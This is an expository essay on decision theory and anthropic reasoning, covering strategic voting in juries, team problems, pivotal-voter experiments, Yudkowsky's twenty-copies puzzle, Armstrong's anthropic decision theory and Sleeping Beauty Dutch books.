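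Honest voting is still best in Ann's jury if two guilty votes are enough to convict. Her vote then matters only when Bob and Carol disagree. Their signals cancel, so she should follow her own. When all three vote honestly, the jury is right 78.4% of the time. More generally, suppose conviction takes *k* votes and all signals are equally accurate. If the other jurors vote honestly, a juror's vote matters only when exactly *k* − 1 of them have "guilty" signals. Her own signal then brings the total to *k* or leaves it at *k* − 1. Voting honestly is therefore best exactly when *k* "guilty" signals justify a conviction and *k* − 1 do not, which is also what makes *k* the right number to require. Unanimity requires too much evidence in Ann's jury, and her guilty vote partly corrects for that.

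The correction can go badly wrong in a larger jury. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a unanimity rule can make both kinds of error likely, and that a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Ann's example behaves in this way when more jurors join:

| Jurors, all of whom must agree | Innocent convicted, honest voting | Guilty convicted, honest voting | Chance of voting guilty on "innocent", in equilibrium | Innocent convicted, in equilibrium | Guilty convicted, in equilibrium |
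|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 34.3% | 31% | 14.1% | 50.1% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 11.8% | 65% | 18.6% | 51.5% |
| 12 | less than 0.0001% | 1.4% | 82% | 20.7% | 52.2% |

If twelve jurors who must agree all voted honestly, they would almost never convict anyone. In equilibrium they do not always vote honestly, and the jury convicts a fifth of innocent defendants and frees almost half of guilty ones. If seven votes out of twelve were enough to convict, honest voting would be stable, and the jury would convict 3.9% of innocent defendants and free 11.8% of guilty ones. Under the unanimity rule, adding jurors raises the share of innocent defendants convicted towards about 23%. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the name "Jury Paradox" for the fact that this error does not vanish as the jury grows.

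The example treats the two errors as equally bad, which no criminal court does. If the jurors want to convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the original jury of three can vote honestly. In the pivotal case, guilt is 70% likely if a juror's own signal is "innocent", which is too low to convict, and 92.7% likely if it is "guilty", which is just enough. Twelve jurors with the same standard still cannot vote honestly, because eleven "guilty" signals and one "innocent" signal make guilt far more than 90% likely. Unanimity can still protect the innocent quite well if jurors are cautious enough. In the corresponding equilibrium, the twelve jurors convict only about 0.5% of innocent defendants, but they also free about 86% of guilty ones.

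Real jurors also talk. If Ann, Bob and Carol compare signals first and then vote together for the likelier verdict, they are right 78.4% of the time even under unanimity. None of them has a reason to lie, since they all want the same thing and a false report could only mislead the others. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the model to include communication and mistrials. If the jury must also be unanimous to acquit, Ann's vote can make a difference when the others both vote innocent, as well as when they both vote guilty. The first case is evidence of innocence, so the fact that her vote matters no longer points only towards guilt.

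By the same reasoning, a voter should sometimes abstain. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only voters, and a coin toss settles a tie. Bob knows the truth, while Ann has no signal and thinks guilt is 60% likely. If she votes guilty, her vote matters only when it cancels Bob's correct vote, so she should abstain. Now add Carol, who votes guilty regardless of the evidence. Ann should vote innocent, against her own opinion, because this cancels Carol's vote and leaves the decision to Bob. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had modelled such behaviour in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996).

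### The best plan is stable, but a stable plan need not be the best

Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that the best joint plan is a Nash equilibrium in any group with a common payoff, including a jury, as nay was in the coin game. This is because if Ann could gain by changing her own rule, the whole group would gain too, so the plan could not have been the best.

A similar result holds when the members must all use the same rule. Suppose Ann could gain by changing her rule while the others kept theirs. If all three jurors moved their rules slightly in that direction, the jury would gain about three times as much as from Ann's slight move alone. So under the best shared rule, no juror can gain by changing only her own. This is why the best value of *x* in the jury is also the one at which an "innocent" juror is indifferent between the two votes.

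The converse fails here too, since the three-person jury has several stable plans of different quality:

| Plan under unanimity | Correct verdicts | Can one juror improve it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone always votes innocent | 50% | No |
| Everyone votes honestly | 65.8% | Yes |
| Everyone votes guilty on "guilty", and 31% of the time on "innocent" | 68.0% | No |
| Ann votes honestly, and the others always vote guilty | 70% | No |

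In the first plan no vote is ever pivotal, so nobody has a reason to change. Unlike the bad answer in the coin game, this plan is fragile. If Bob and Carol sometimes vote guilty by accident, whatever they saw, Ann's vote occasionally matters. She learns nothing about the defendant from these accidents, so with a "guilty" signal she should vote guilty. Under the 68% plan, the jury would do better if Ann voted guilty slightly more often on an "innocent" signal and Bob slightly less often, but neither change helps without the other.

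Economists drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to juries. Jacob Marschak introduced team problems in 1955 as a model of cooperative decisions. He and Roy Radner developed them in *Team Decision Problems* (1955) and the book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In their terms, every plan in the table except honest voting is person-by-person optimal, but only the last plan is team-optimal.

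As de Waal and van Schuppen (2000) explain in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, Radner found that the two coincide if the members choose from a continuous range and the cost is a smooth, *convex* (roughly, bowl-shaped) function of their choices. The expected cost must also meet a technical condition. If no member can lower the cost alone, the cost surface is flat in each member's direction. Because the surface is smooth, it is then flat in every direction, and a bowl is flat only at the bottom, where the cost is lowest.

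Suppose Ann picks a number *a* and Bob a number *b*, and together they pay (*a* − 3)² + (*b* − 3)² + 10(*a* − *b*)² dollars. They would like both numbers to be 3, but the last term adds a charge if the numbers differ. If both start at 0, they pay $18. Ann can save a little by moving to 0.1, Bob can then follow, and by taking turns they approach 3. If they can choose only whole numbers, even the smallest step toward 3 by either one alone raises the cost to $23, so they are stuck at 0, although they would pay nothing if both moved to 3.

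Votes, like whole numbers, do not form a continuous range. Letting the jurors randomise gives them one, but the chance of a conviction is then the product of their separate probabilities, which is not a bowl-shaped function. De Waal and van Schuppen faced a similar obstacle with networked computers, each of which has to run a task itself or send it to another machine. They remark that team theory had few fundamental results after more than forty years.

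### Whether people condition on being pivotal

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in groups of three and six. Some groups needed a majority for the equivalent of a conviction, and others needed unanimity. Some groups could also deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted to convict even though their private information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fitted the theory well, but the group verdicts did not.

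Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, point out that such votes don't prove that anyone has reasoned about being pivotal. Under unanimity, a single innocent vote frees the defendant, so someone who dislikes deciding the outcome alone may vote guilty for that reason. People may also have mistaken beliefs about how others vote, and almost any vote is rational under some such belief.

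They therefore replaced the other voters with two computers and told each participant how the computers would vote. They filled a jar with ten balls, one to nine of them red and the rest blue, and drew one at random. The computers saw the ball but the participant did not. If it was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each independently voted blue with a stated probability and otherwise voted red. The participant then voted without seeing their votes, and won $2 if the majority vote matched the ball's color.

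The computers can disagree only when the ball is blue, so the participant should always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. Suppose seven are red, and each computer votes blue half the time when the ball is blue. Voting red then wins 77.5% of the time, and voting blue wins 92.5%. To see that they should vote blue, participants only had to notice when their vote could matter, without guessing anyone's strategy or calculating a posterior.

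After 40 rounds, only 19% of the 60 people who received no feedback had settled on voting for the right colour, compared with 47% of the 58 who saw the ball and all the votes after each round. Two questions that hinted at the answer made almost no difference. A full written explanation helped more, raising the share from 28% to 57% among people without feedback and from 52% to 62% among those with it.

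Many people erred by simply voting for the more common colour in the jar, and others by voting for the colour that a computer was more likely to choose.

In a second experiment, 58 new participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own. Of these, 78% voted correctly, because most people who see the computers disagree can work out that the ball is blue. The experimenters then asked the same group to advise someone who would vote without seeing the other votes, and only 21% gave the right advice. People seem able to learn from votes they see, but not from votes they have to imagine. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), gives the same explanation and reports that between 50% and 80% of people vote badly, depending on feedback.

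A third experiment, with 61 people, suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to private information. Neither computer had information about the ball's colour, and the participant won if at least one of the three votes matched it. The computers' rules ensured that at least one of them always voted red, so the participant could guarantee a win by voting blue. About 65% of participants failed to see this.

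Auctions and trading games pose the same problem, since an offer matters only if the seller accepts it. Esponda and Vespa describe a test by Gary Charness and Dan Levin in which a buyer bids on a card that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 119. The seller accepts any offer of at least the card's value, and the buyer then receives one and a half times that value. An offer of 20 succeeds only when the card is worth 20, and gains the buyer 5 on average. An offer of 119 always succeeds but loses 14.75 on average, yet about half the buyers made it.

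Later evidence on juries is mixed. In the dissertation *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward ran several variations on the jury game. In most of them, many participants behaved as if they conditioned on being pivotal, but in one they largely failed to do so. Ward suggests that the other voters' strategies in that variation may have been too counterintuitive to learn from.

### How the jurors differ from the deciders

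When Ann was a decider, the other deciders knew nothing about the coin that she didn't, so imagining their shared answer couldn't improve on her 90%. In the jury, Bob's and Carol's votes depend on signals that Ann hasn't seen. Supposing that they both voted guilty therefore gives her evidence, and an honest voter errs by ignoring it. A juror avoids this mistake by also conditioning on those votes, whereas the deciders avoided theirs by evaluating the whole policy from the prior.

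The jury puzzle doesn't need linked decisions either. Ann has to know how the other votes depend on the truth, but the other voters needn't reason at all, as the experiments with computers show. CDT therefore handles her problem without a special rule about pivotal votes, because her vote affects the outcome only in the pivotal cases. As in the coin game, however, CDT can keep her following a poor plan if she expects the others to follow one.

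If the jurors' decisions are linked, the familiar trouble with EDT returns. Suppose all three always vote guilty on a "guilty" signal and are certain to make the same choice on an "innocent" one. Ann sees "innocent". If she votes guilty, so does everyone else, and the conviction has a 30% chance of being right. If she votes innocent, the acquittal has a 70% chance of being right. EDT therefore recommends honest voting. UDT agrees, because honest voting gives the right verdict 65.8% of the time, the best any shared rule can achieve without randomising.

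UDT and EDT give different answers once the jurors may randomise. UDT picks the best shared rule, under which jurors vote guilty on 31% of "innocent" signals and 68.0% of verdicts are correct. EDT, applied after Ann has seen "innocent", picks a rate of about 17%, which gives 67.5% correct verdicts. It leaves out the trials in which Ann sees "guilty" and another juror sees "innocent", where the others' extra guilty votes help most. The coin calculation likewise left out the games in which Ann was not a decider. If the jurors can tell themselves apart and agree on roles beforehand, UDT can choose a better plan: Ann votes honestly, Bob and Carol always vote guilty, and the jury is right 70% of the time.

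## Twenty copies in green and red rooms

The deciders and the jurors were all different people, but Yudkowsky's original puzzle, from September 2009, uses twenty copies of one person. He first took it as a lesson about reasoning that starts from one's own existence.

While Dora sleeps, an organiser makes twenty copies of her, each with all her memories and each in a separate room. The colours of the rooms depend on a binary digit of pi that Dora has never looked up. If the digit is 1, eighteen rooms are green and two are red. If it is 0, two are green and eighteen are red. The organiser asks every copy in a green room whether to pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one. The organiser does this only if they all say yes. If they disagree, every copy loses $50.

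Yudkowsky assumes that the copies care about each other's money as much as their own. He needs this assumption because a selfish copy in a green room would gain a dollar whatever the digit was.

Suppose they all say yes. If the digit is 1, eighteen copies gain $1 and two lose $3, a total gain of $12. If it is 0, two copies gain $1 and eighteen lose $3, a total loss of $52. Before she goes to sleep, Dora gives each digit a probability of 1/2. She therefore expects a loss of $20 and wants her copies to say no. But waking in a green room is nine times as likely if the digit is 1 as if it is 0. A copy who wakes in one raises her probability that the digit is 1 to 90%, and expects a total gain of 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60.

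Yudkowsky first suspected that the copies were counting their friends in green rooms twice, once in the payoff and once in the probability of being one of them. To take the friends out of the payoff, he wrote a second version in which the copies care only about how many paperclips exist. If they all say yes, the organiser makes one paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys three if it is 0. If they disagree, the organiser destroys five.

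| If every copy in a green room says yes | Digit is 1 | Digit is 0 | Average at 50% | Average at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total money | +$12 | −$52 | −$20 | +$5.60 |
| Paperclips | +1 | −3 | −1 | +0.6 |

The conflict survives, so neither selfishness nor affection between copies can be the cause. (A different double counting remains, since up to eighteen linked answers still produce one result.)

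### An argument against updating, and its price

If Dora could alter her copies in advance, she would stop them from updating from 50% to 90%. Yudkowsky concluded that any agent able to rewrite its own reasoning would give up updating on anthropic evidence, whatever its goals. He finds arguments of this form persuasive in general, because they show that a way of deciding fails by its own standards. Giving up anthropic updates also seemed a small loss, because reasoning about observers and reference classes was already confused.

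But declining to condition on your own observation creates a problem in cosmology. Some theories imply a universe so large that matter sometimes comes together by chance into a working brain, complete with memories of a life that never happened. Physicists call this a *Boltzmann brain*. A natural reason to think you aren't one is that your experiences are orderly and stay orderly, which would be very unlikely if you were a chance fluctuation. This argument conditions on what *you* observe. Without that step, you know only that somebody, somewhere, has experiences like yours, and this is also true in a universe where nearly everyone who has them is a Boltzmann brain.

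Yudkowsky was unwilling to accept that he might as well be a Boltzmann brain. He left the puzzle open and asked whether some other form of inference could reject this conclusion without relying on subjective experience.

One reply from the updateless side was that a follower of UDT doesn't have to decide which kind of brain is doing the thinking, because the same reasoning takes place in both kinds and a policy applies to both. A chance brain falls apart almost at once, so nearly all the good a policy can do comes from the ordinary brains that follow it. This is a sensible guide to action, but it doesn't tell Dora what to believe about her past, and Yudkowsky's worry was at least partly about belief.

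### Whether the copies make a difference

Psy-Kosh's marble version undermined the argument in a different way, by replacing the copies with twenty ordinary people. The bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, or the reverse, and with Yudkowsky's payoffs the averages are again −$20 and +$5.60. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point and added a note to his article saying that Psy-Kosh had turned the puzzle into a non-anthropic one.

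The marble case shows that the inference proves too much. If the conflict is a reason for Dora's copies not to update on a green room, it is an equally good reason for Ann not to update on a green marble, which hardly anyone would accept.

Some readers thought the marble version was an anthropic problem, even though it looked ordinary. A person who draws a red marble takes no part in the decision, so one of them argued that, for the purposes of the group's bet, the organiser might as well have thrown that person out. On this view, not being a decider amounts to not existing. The group then learns only that somebody drew green, which was certain from the start, so the probability stays at 50%.

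Suppose the organiser of Dora's game makes only the copies for the green rooms, so that there are eighteen copies if the digit is 1 and two if it is 0. Saying yes to the paperclip bet still loses one paperclip on average, because the copies in red rooms did nothing in the original game. So for choosing a policy, at least, non-deciders might indeed as well not exist.

If there are twenty copies whatever the digit, a copy who sees green should be 90% confident under SIA, and also under SSA if the reference class is all the copies. Without the red rooms, SIA still gives 90% but SSA gives 50%, because every copy sees green in either world. Ann stays at 90% under all the rules, because she would still have existed with a red marble, although she would not have been in the bet.

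Ape in the coat used Psy-Kosh's version in 2023 to argue that anthropic problems need no special theory. On this view, "I" in the puzzle means a person who might have seen either colour, and ordinary probability theory already covers such a person. A critic objected that this treats "I" as somebody picked at random from the twenty, which nobody had established. Ape in the coat replied that either I was always going to see green, in which case seeing it teaches me nothing and there is no paradox, or I might have seen red, in which case the answer is 90%. A commenter on *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?* makes the same point by asking why calling a question "anthropic" should change how probability works. The commenter allows that such problems can differ from ordinary ones, but only in ways that general probability theory can express.

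Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, goes further and replaces the people in a well-known thought experiment with green balls. In the original, three people receive an emerald in one century and five thousand in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know the date, the later century seems more likely. In Burock's version, the balls come in groups of three and five thousand, and you guess which group the ball in your hand came from. The probability that it came from the larger group is 5,000/5,003, the same as for the later century in the original, and the intuition is the same too.

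According to Burock, what you can infer from seeing a marble depends on how it was chosen. Suppose one box holds one marble and another holds a hundred. If somebody picks a box at random and then shows you a marble from it, you learn nothing about which box they picked. If somebody instead picks one of the 101 marbles at random, the odds are 100 to 1 that it came from the fuller box. People create anthropic puzzles by not specifying how the choice was made.

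This helps with the green rooms. If the organiser had guaranteed that Dora would wake in a green room, she would learn nothing from the colour. No one guaranteed that, so the colour can be evidence. But Burock also holds that things nobody can tell apart do not count as separate outcomes, so a thousand identical marbles count as one. Eighteen exact copies would then count for no more than two, and the probability for Dora's copies would return to 50%. That seems doubtful even for marbles, since a blind draw from Psy-Kosh's bucket produces green nine times out of ten even though nobody can tell its eighteen green marbles apart.

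### "I am in a green room" and "someone is in a green room"

The probability a copy assigns to the digit being 1 depends on how she describes what she has learned. Conditioning on "I am in a green room" gives 90%, because that was nine times as likely if the digit is 1. "Someone is in a green room" was certain whatever the digit, so conditioning on it leaves the probability at 50%. If that were all she had learned, her view would agree with the plan Dora made before she slept.

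Katja Grace, in *Your existence is informative*, argues that "this planet has life" gives more information than "some planet has life". If a universe has two planets, there are four possible worlds: life on both planets, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. "Some planet has life" excludes only the lifeless world, while "this planet has life" also excludes the world in which only the other planet has life. If all four worlds were equally likely to begin with, the probability of life on both planets is 1/3 given that some planet has life and 1/2 given that this planet does.

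It is harder to say which planet is "this planet" in a world where you were never born, because the planets have no distinguishing marks. If we defined "this planet" as one that has life in every world where there is any, the two statements would exclude exactly the same worlds, but Grace answers that you would no longer know that you were on "this planet". You might be on the other one, which has life only when both do. The redefinition only changes which information you are missing. The same happens if we define "the decider" as a particular copy who is in a green room whatever the digit is. A copy who wakes in a green room can't be sure that she is that decider, because at least one other copy is in a green room too.

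Grace also draws on an argument by Bostrom about science in a very large world. Suppose a thousand laboratories measure the temperature of the same liquid. Each has a 99% chance of reading it correctly and, if the liquid is at 20 degrees, a 1% chance of reading 15. Someone will then almost certainly read 15 whether or not the liquid is at 15, so learning only that somebody read 15 tells you almost nothing. But scientists plainly reason from their own readings, and your own reading of 15 favours 15 over 20 by 99 to 1.

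Grace is criticizing a more careful version of the "someone" view. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes that you should condition on everything you remember, including irrelevant details, but ignore the fact that the memories are yours. You have then learned that somebody with exactly these memories exists.

Neal's example is an experiment with one to twenty subjects, each number being equally likely. Every subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. You were more likely to be recruited if there were many subjects, so twenty subjects should now be twenty times as probable as one. If you condition only on "some subject got heads, tails, tails", you get the wrong ratio, about seven.

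Your full evidence is that some subject got heads, tails, tails and also has your age, hair colour, kind of schooling and taste in food. The chance that any given subject fits all this is minute, so the chance that at least one does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. The ratio therefore becomes twenty, as it should. Ordinary people can thus replace "I" with "someone with all these memories" and get practically the same answer.

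### How far the narrow reading helps

Exact copies, by contrast, have no private memories to tell them apart. Whatever the digit is, some copy remembers Dora's life and sees green, so Neal's rule leaves the credence of a copy in a green room at 50%. SSA with the narrowest reference class also gives 50%, for the same reason.

At 50%, a follower of EDT who treats all the answers as linked expects that saying yes would lose $20, or one paperclip, so she says no. Her decision matches Dora's plan.

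It also works when the copies bet separately. Suppose the organiser offers every copy in a green room a coupon that pays $1 if the digit is 1, and each copy can buy it or not, whatever the others do. Dora cares about the total. If each copy pays *x* dollars, the total is worth

1/2 × 18(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × 2*x* = 9 − 10*x*

to her in advance, so she wants them to buy at any price below 90 cents. What a copy is actually willing to pay depends on both her probability and her decision theory:

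| Probability that the digit is 1 | Highest price under CDT | Highest price under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 cents | 90 cents |
| 90% | 90 cents | 99 cents |

Under CDT a copy counts only her own coupon, so her price equals her probability. Under EDT she counts every coupon that the linked copies will buy, eighteen in one case and two in the other. CDT with 90% and EDT with 50% both give the right price. A copy who combines EDT with 90% double counts and will buy at 95 cents, which loses the group 50 cents on average. A copy who combines CDT with 50% turns down coupons at 60 cents that Dora wanted her to buy.

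So EDT with the narrow reading gets both the group bet and the coupons right. The trouble is that it needs the copies to be exactly alike. Suppose each copy in a green room tosses a coin a few times before answering. The tosses have nothing to do with pi. But "somebody in a green room got this sequence" is more likely with eighteen people tossing than with two, so a copy who follows Neal's rule moves towards 90%:

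| Tosses before answering | Probability that the digit is 1 | Value of yes, in money | Value of yes, in paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −$20.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 57% | −$15.43 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 69% | −$7.55 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 80% | −$1.11 | +0.18 |
| 4 | 85% | +$2.41 | +0.40 |
| 10 | 90% | +$5.55 | +0.60 |

Every sequence of tosses of a given length has the same effect, so the copies all reach the same probability and their answers stay linked. Followers of EDT accept the paperclip bet after three tosses and also accept the bet for money after four. A few tosses that carry no information about the digit therefore restore the original conflict.

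The table also shows a second fault. Before the first toss, a copy is at 50% but knows she will be at 57% afterwards, however the coin lands. Normally, if you know your probability is about to rise, you should raise it now. Armstrong (2019) makes this objection to Neal's rule in *Anthropics*. Neal can reply that he never meant the rule for such cases. He advises considering only universes too small to contain two people with exactly the same memories, and warns that fantastic assumptions can sometimes lead to spurious conclusions. That is fair, but it means the rule doesn't apply to Dora's copies while they are identical, which is the only time it gives them 50%.

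The rival rules have similar problems. In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* (2018), Armstrong makes the same objection to SIA. In the version of Dora's game without red rooms, for example, she goes to sleep with a credence of 50%, knowing that every copy who wakes will have a credence of 90%. Armstrong also argues that under SSA, one can make decisions that change the probability of past events.

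Neal tests such rules by imagining that the observer has a companion. Two reasonable people who share all their information should agree, so a rule that makes them disagree is suspect. He shows that followers of SSA can disagree with their companions if each counts only observers of their own kind.

The test counts against the narrow reading. Suppose twenty visitors each enter one of Dora's rooms, chosen at random, and Bob enters a green one. He is an ordinary person who could have walked into a red room, so he gives the digit 1 a probability of 90%. The copy he meets there still gives it 50%. When he tells her his name, she can rule out every world in which Bob went to a red room, so she also moves to 90%. But any of the other nineteen names would have had the same effect, so it is hard to believe that she needed to hear one.

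People who existed before the game already have names and histories, so no choice of reference class could lower Ann's probability to 50% when she heard that she was a decider. The anthropic solution therefore works for perfect duplicates but not for the ten people raising money for charity, although both groups face the same conflict between the plan and the updated calculation.

### Betting without a probability

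Armstrong doubts that there is a correct probability for exact copies to find. Suppose the organiser plays Dora's game twenty times and each digit comes up ten times. Then 200 copies wake in green rooms. If each of them guesses that the digit is 1, 180 of the 200 guesses are right (90%), but they are right in only ten of the twenty games (50%). Ann could settle on one of these figures by recording her own marbles over many games, but no copy of Dora can keep such a record because none lives through more than one game.

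His *anthropic decision theory* does not need an answer. It uses only the probabilities an outsider would assign (here 1/2 for each digit), what the agent cares about, and which decisions are linked. He defines a linking as any restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could make. "We will both choose the same" and "we will choose differently" are both linkings.

Some linkings are *self-confirming*, meaning that if both agents believe them, they act in a way that makes them true. Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they believe that they will choose the same, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because it leads both to betray. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory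 accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who will also accept it, and then maximises expected value given that linking. In Yudkowsky's game, the copies accept that they will all answer alike. Saying yes then has an expected value of −$20 or −1 paperclip, so they say no.

In separate bets, the answer depends on whom the copies care about. Here is the method applied to the coupon that pays $1 if the digit is 1:

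| What a copy in a green room cares about | Highest price she will pay |
|---|---|
| A cause to which all the winnings go | 90 cents |
| The total winnings of all the copies | 90 cents |
| The average winnings of all twenty copies | 90 cents |
| The average winnings of the copies in green rooms | 50 cents |
| Only her own body | 90 cents |
| Whoever has her present state of mind | 50 cents |

The first two rows repeat Dora's calculation in advance. Averaging over all twenty copies divides both sides of that calculation by twenty, so the result is the same. Averaging over green rooms alone gives a different result, because each copy there gains 1 − *x* if the digit is 1 and loses *x* if it is 0, however many green rooms there are. At equal odds, buying is then worthwhile only below 50 cents.

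Selfishness can mean two things here. A copy who cares only about her own body takes into account that it was nine times as likely to be in a green room if the digit is 1 as it would be otherwise, while a copy who cares about whoever has her present state of mind will find such a person in a green room whatever the digit is.

A copy who pays 90 cents bets as SIA would suggest, and one who pays 50 cents bets as SSA with a narrow reference class would suggest. Yet both use the same probability of 1/2, so their bets cannot settle the argument about belief.

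Choosing whose winnings to average is also similar to choosing a reference class. Suppose a copy cares about the average winnings across the green rooms plus some outsiders who aren't involved in the bet. With ten outsiders, her highest price rises from 50 cents to 79, and with a hundred it rises to 89. Under SSA, widening the reference class changes the probability in a similar way. Neal treats this as a reason to reject reference classes altogether. He writes that the choice of a class reflects an ethical judgement if it reflects anything, and that ethics should not alter our beliefs about facts. Armstrong accepts that the choice is ethical and uses it to decide whose winnings count.

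Armstrong uses the same idea to answer a standard objection to SIA, Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher*. Two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher declares, without waiting for an experiment, that SIA makes the larger universe all but certain, and offers to bet on it at enormous odds. Under Armstrong's theory, a philosopher who cares only about personal winnings will bet at even odds. One who cares about everyone's total will accept the enormous odds, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers make the same winning bet. That wager is still strange, but the size of the stakes makes it reasonable, and the philosopher need not claim to know more than the physicists.

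Armstrong justifies these verdicts with three principles, without assuming a probability. The first is that an agent can commit future selves who share its goals to a course of action. This covers the first few rows of the table, since Dora can decide for her copies before she sleeps. If the organiser had built the copies from scratch, nobody would have been there to commit them, so the second principle is that how a situation came about makes no difference if the choices, probabilities and results are the same.

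Selfish copies need a third principle, because they want different things and Dora cannot speak for all of them. It requires agents to make the same decision in any two situations with the same possible linked decisions and the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist can object that this assumes the link between decisions is relevant, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong answers that selfish agents would all gain if everybody adopted the principle, so they can think of it as a deal. They then have a reason to want the deal, but a causal decision theorist who wakes in a green room with no agreement in place may still see no reason to follow the principle.

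Armstrong's theory is less complete when agents are not identical. He describes two agents who each have an even chance of valuing a coupon at five pence more than its face value. The belief that they will decide alike is self-confirming at low prices, where both would buy, and at high prices, where neither would, but not in the narrow range between. CDT also corresponds to a self-confirming linking, in which each agent expects the other to choose as if their decisions were independent. Agents with different aims may therefore have several linkings to choose from and disagree about which is best. Armstrong says his theory then needs an agreed way of dividing the gains, but he does not supply one.

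## One person who forgets: Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver

Dora's copies answered at the same time, in different rooms. One person can face the same problem if she has to answer several times and forgets each occasion before the next. On Tuesday she can't remember what she decided on Monday, so her choices on the two days are like those of two group members who want the same thing but can't confer.

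The best-known case is the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 article. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter wakes her on Monday only. If it lands tails, the experimenter wakes her on Monday, gives her a drug that makes her forget it, and wakes her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. How probable should she then think it is that the coin landed heads?

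*Thirders* answer 1/3. Elga argued that if the experiment took place many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads. He also imagined that the experimenter tosses the coin on Monday evening, which makes no difference to when Beauty wakes. If she then learns that it is Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because nobody has tossed the coin yet. If she instead learns that the coin landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely. So the three possible situations (heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday) are equally probable.

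*Halfers* answer 1/2. The philosopher David Lewis argued that Beauty learns nothing about the coin by waking, because she was certain on Sunday that she would wake. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends this answer by comparing the count of wakings to a game that pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. In the long run a third of the winnings come from heads, but that doesn't make the probability of heads 1/3. Zhang would count experiments instead of wakings. The example of Dora's copies had the same unresolved choice, between counting copies and counting games.

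If we treat each waking as an observer, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3 and SSA gives it 1/2. Halfers disagree about how probable Beauty should consider heads if she learns that it is Monday. Ordinary conditioning removes the 1/4 probability of tails and Tuesday, which raises heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Lewis and Zhang accept this, but *double halfers* keep heads at 1/2.

### Bets that lose money whatever the coin does

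One way to test these answers is to look for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together are sure to lose money. Conitzer (2015) reviews several against Beauty in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*.

Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a pair of bets that guarantees a loss for halfers who raise their probability of heads to 2/3 when they learn it is Monday. For example, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. On Monday the bookmaker tells her the day and offers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Both bets are fair by her own probabilities, so a few cents extra will persuade her to accept them. Together they lose about $5 whichever way the coin lands. Choosing a different decision theory doesn't help her, because she makes each bet only once. Zhang's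 position is open to this objection, but thirders and double halfers refuse the Monday bet.

When the bookmaker doesn't tell Beauty the day, the decision theory matters as much as the probability. Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book of this kind in 2004, and the philosopher Briggs described another in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010). In both, Beauty bets once on Sunday and then gets the same offer at every waking:

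| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock: Sunday | −$15 | +$15 |
| Hitchcock: each waking | +$10 | −$10 |
| Hitchcock: total | −$5 | −$5 |
| Briggs: Sunday | +$15 | −$15 |
| Briggs: each waking | −$20 | +$5 |
| Briggs: total | −$5 | −$5 |

Suppose the bookmaker adds 10 cents to every bet in Briggs's book, whatever its result. Beauty accepts the Sunday bet because it would be fair even without the extra 10 cents. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 because she is a thirder. If she follows EDT, she also assumes that on tails she will accept the waking bet on both days and so win $10, not $5. Without the extra 10 cents, the waking bet is worth −20 × 1/3 + 10 × 2/3 = 0 to her, so with the extra money she accepts it. She ends up losing $4.80 on heads and $4.70 on tails.

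A thirder who follows CDT counts only today's bet. It is worth −20 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = −$3.33, so she refuses it and escapes the book. All four combinations of probability and decision theory are in this table, which leaves out the sweeteners:

| Probability of heads | Decision theory | Value of Hitchcock's waking bet | Value of Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | CDT | $0 (accepts) | −$7.50 |
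| 1/2 | EDT | −$5 | −$5 |
| 1/3 | CDT | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| 1/3 | EDT | −$10 | $0 (accepts) |

On Sunday, a policy of accepting either waking bet has an expected value of −$5, so UDT refuses both. A halfer who follows EDT calculates the same figure. A thirder who follows CDT calculates that figure divided by 1.5, the average number of wakings, and so always makes the same decision.

This is the pattern in the price of Dora's coupons. Let *n*(*w*) be the number of wakings in world *w* and *x*(*w*) the payoff of one bet there. The ex ante value of accepting every time is

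Σ*w* P(*w*) *n*(*w*) *x*(*w*).

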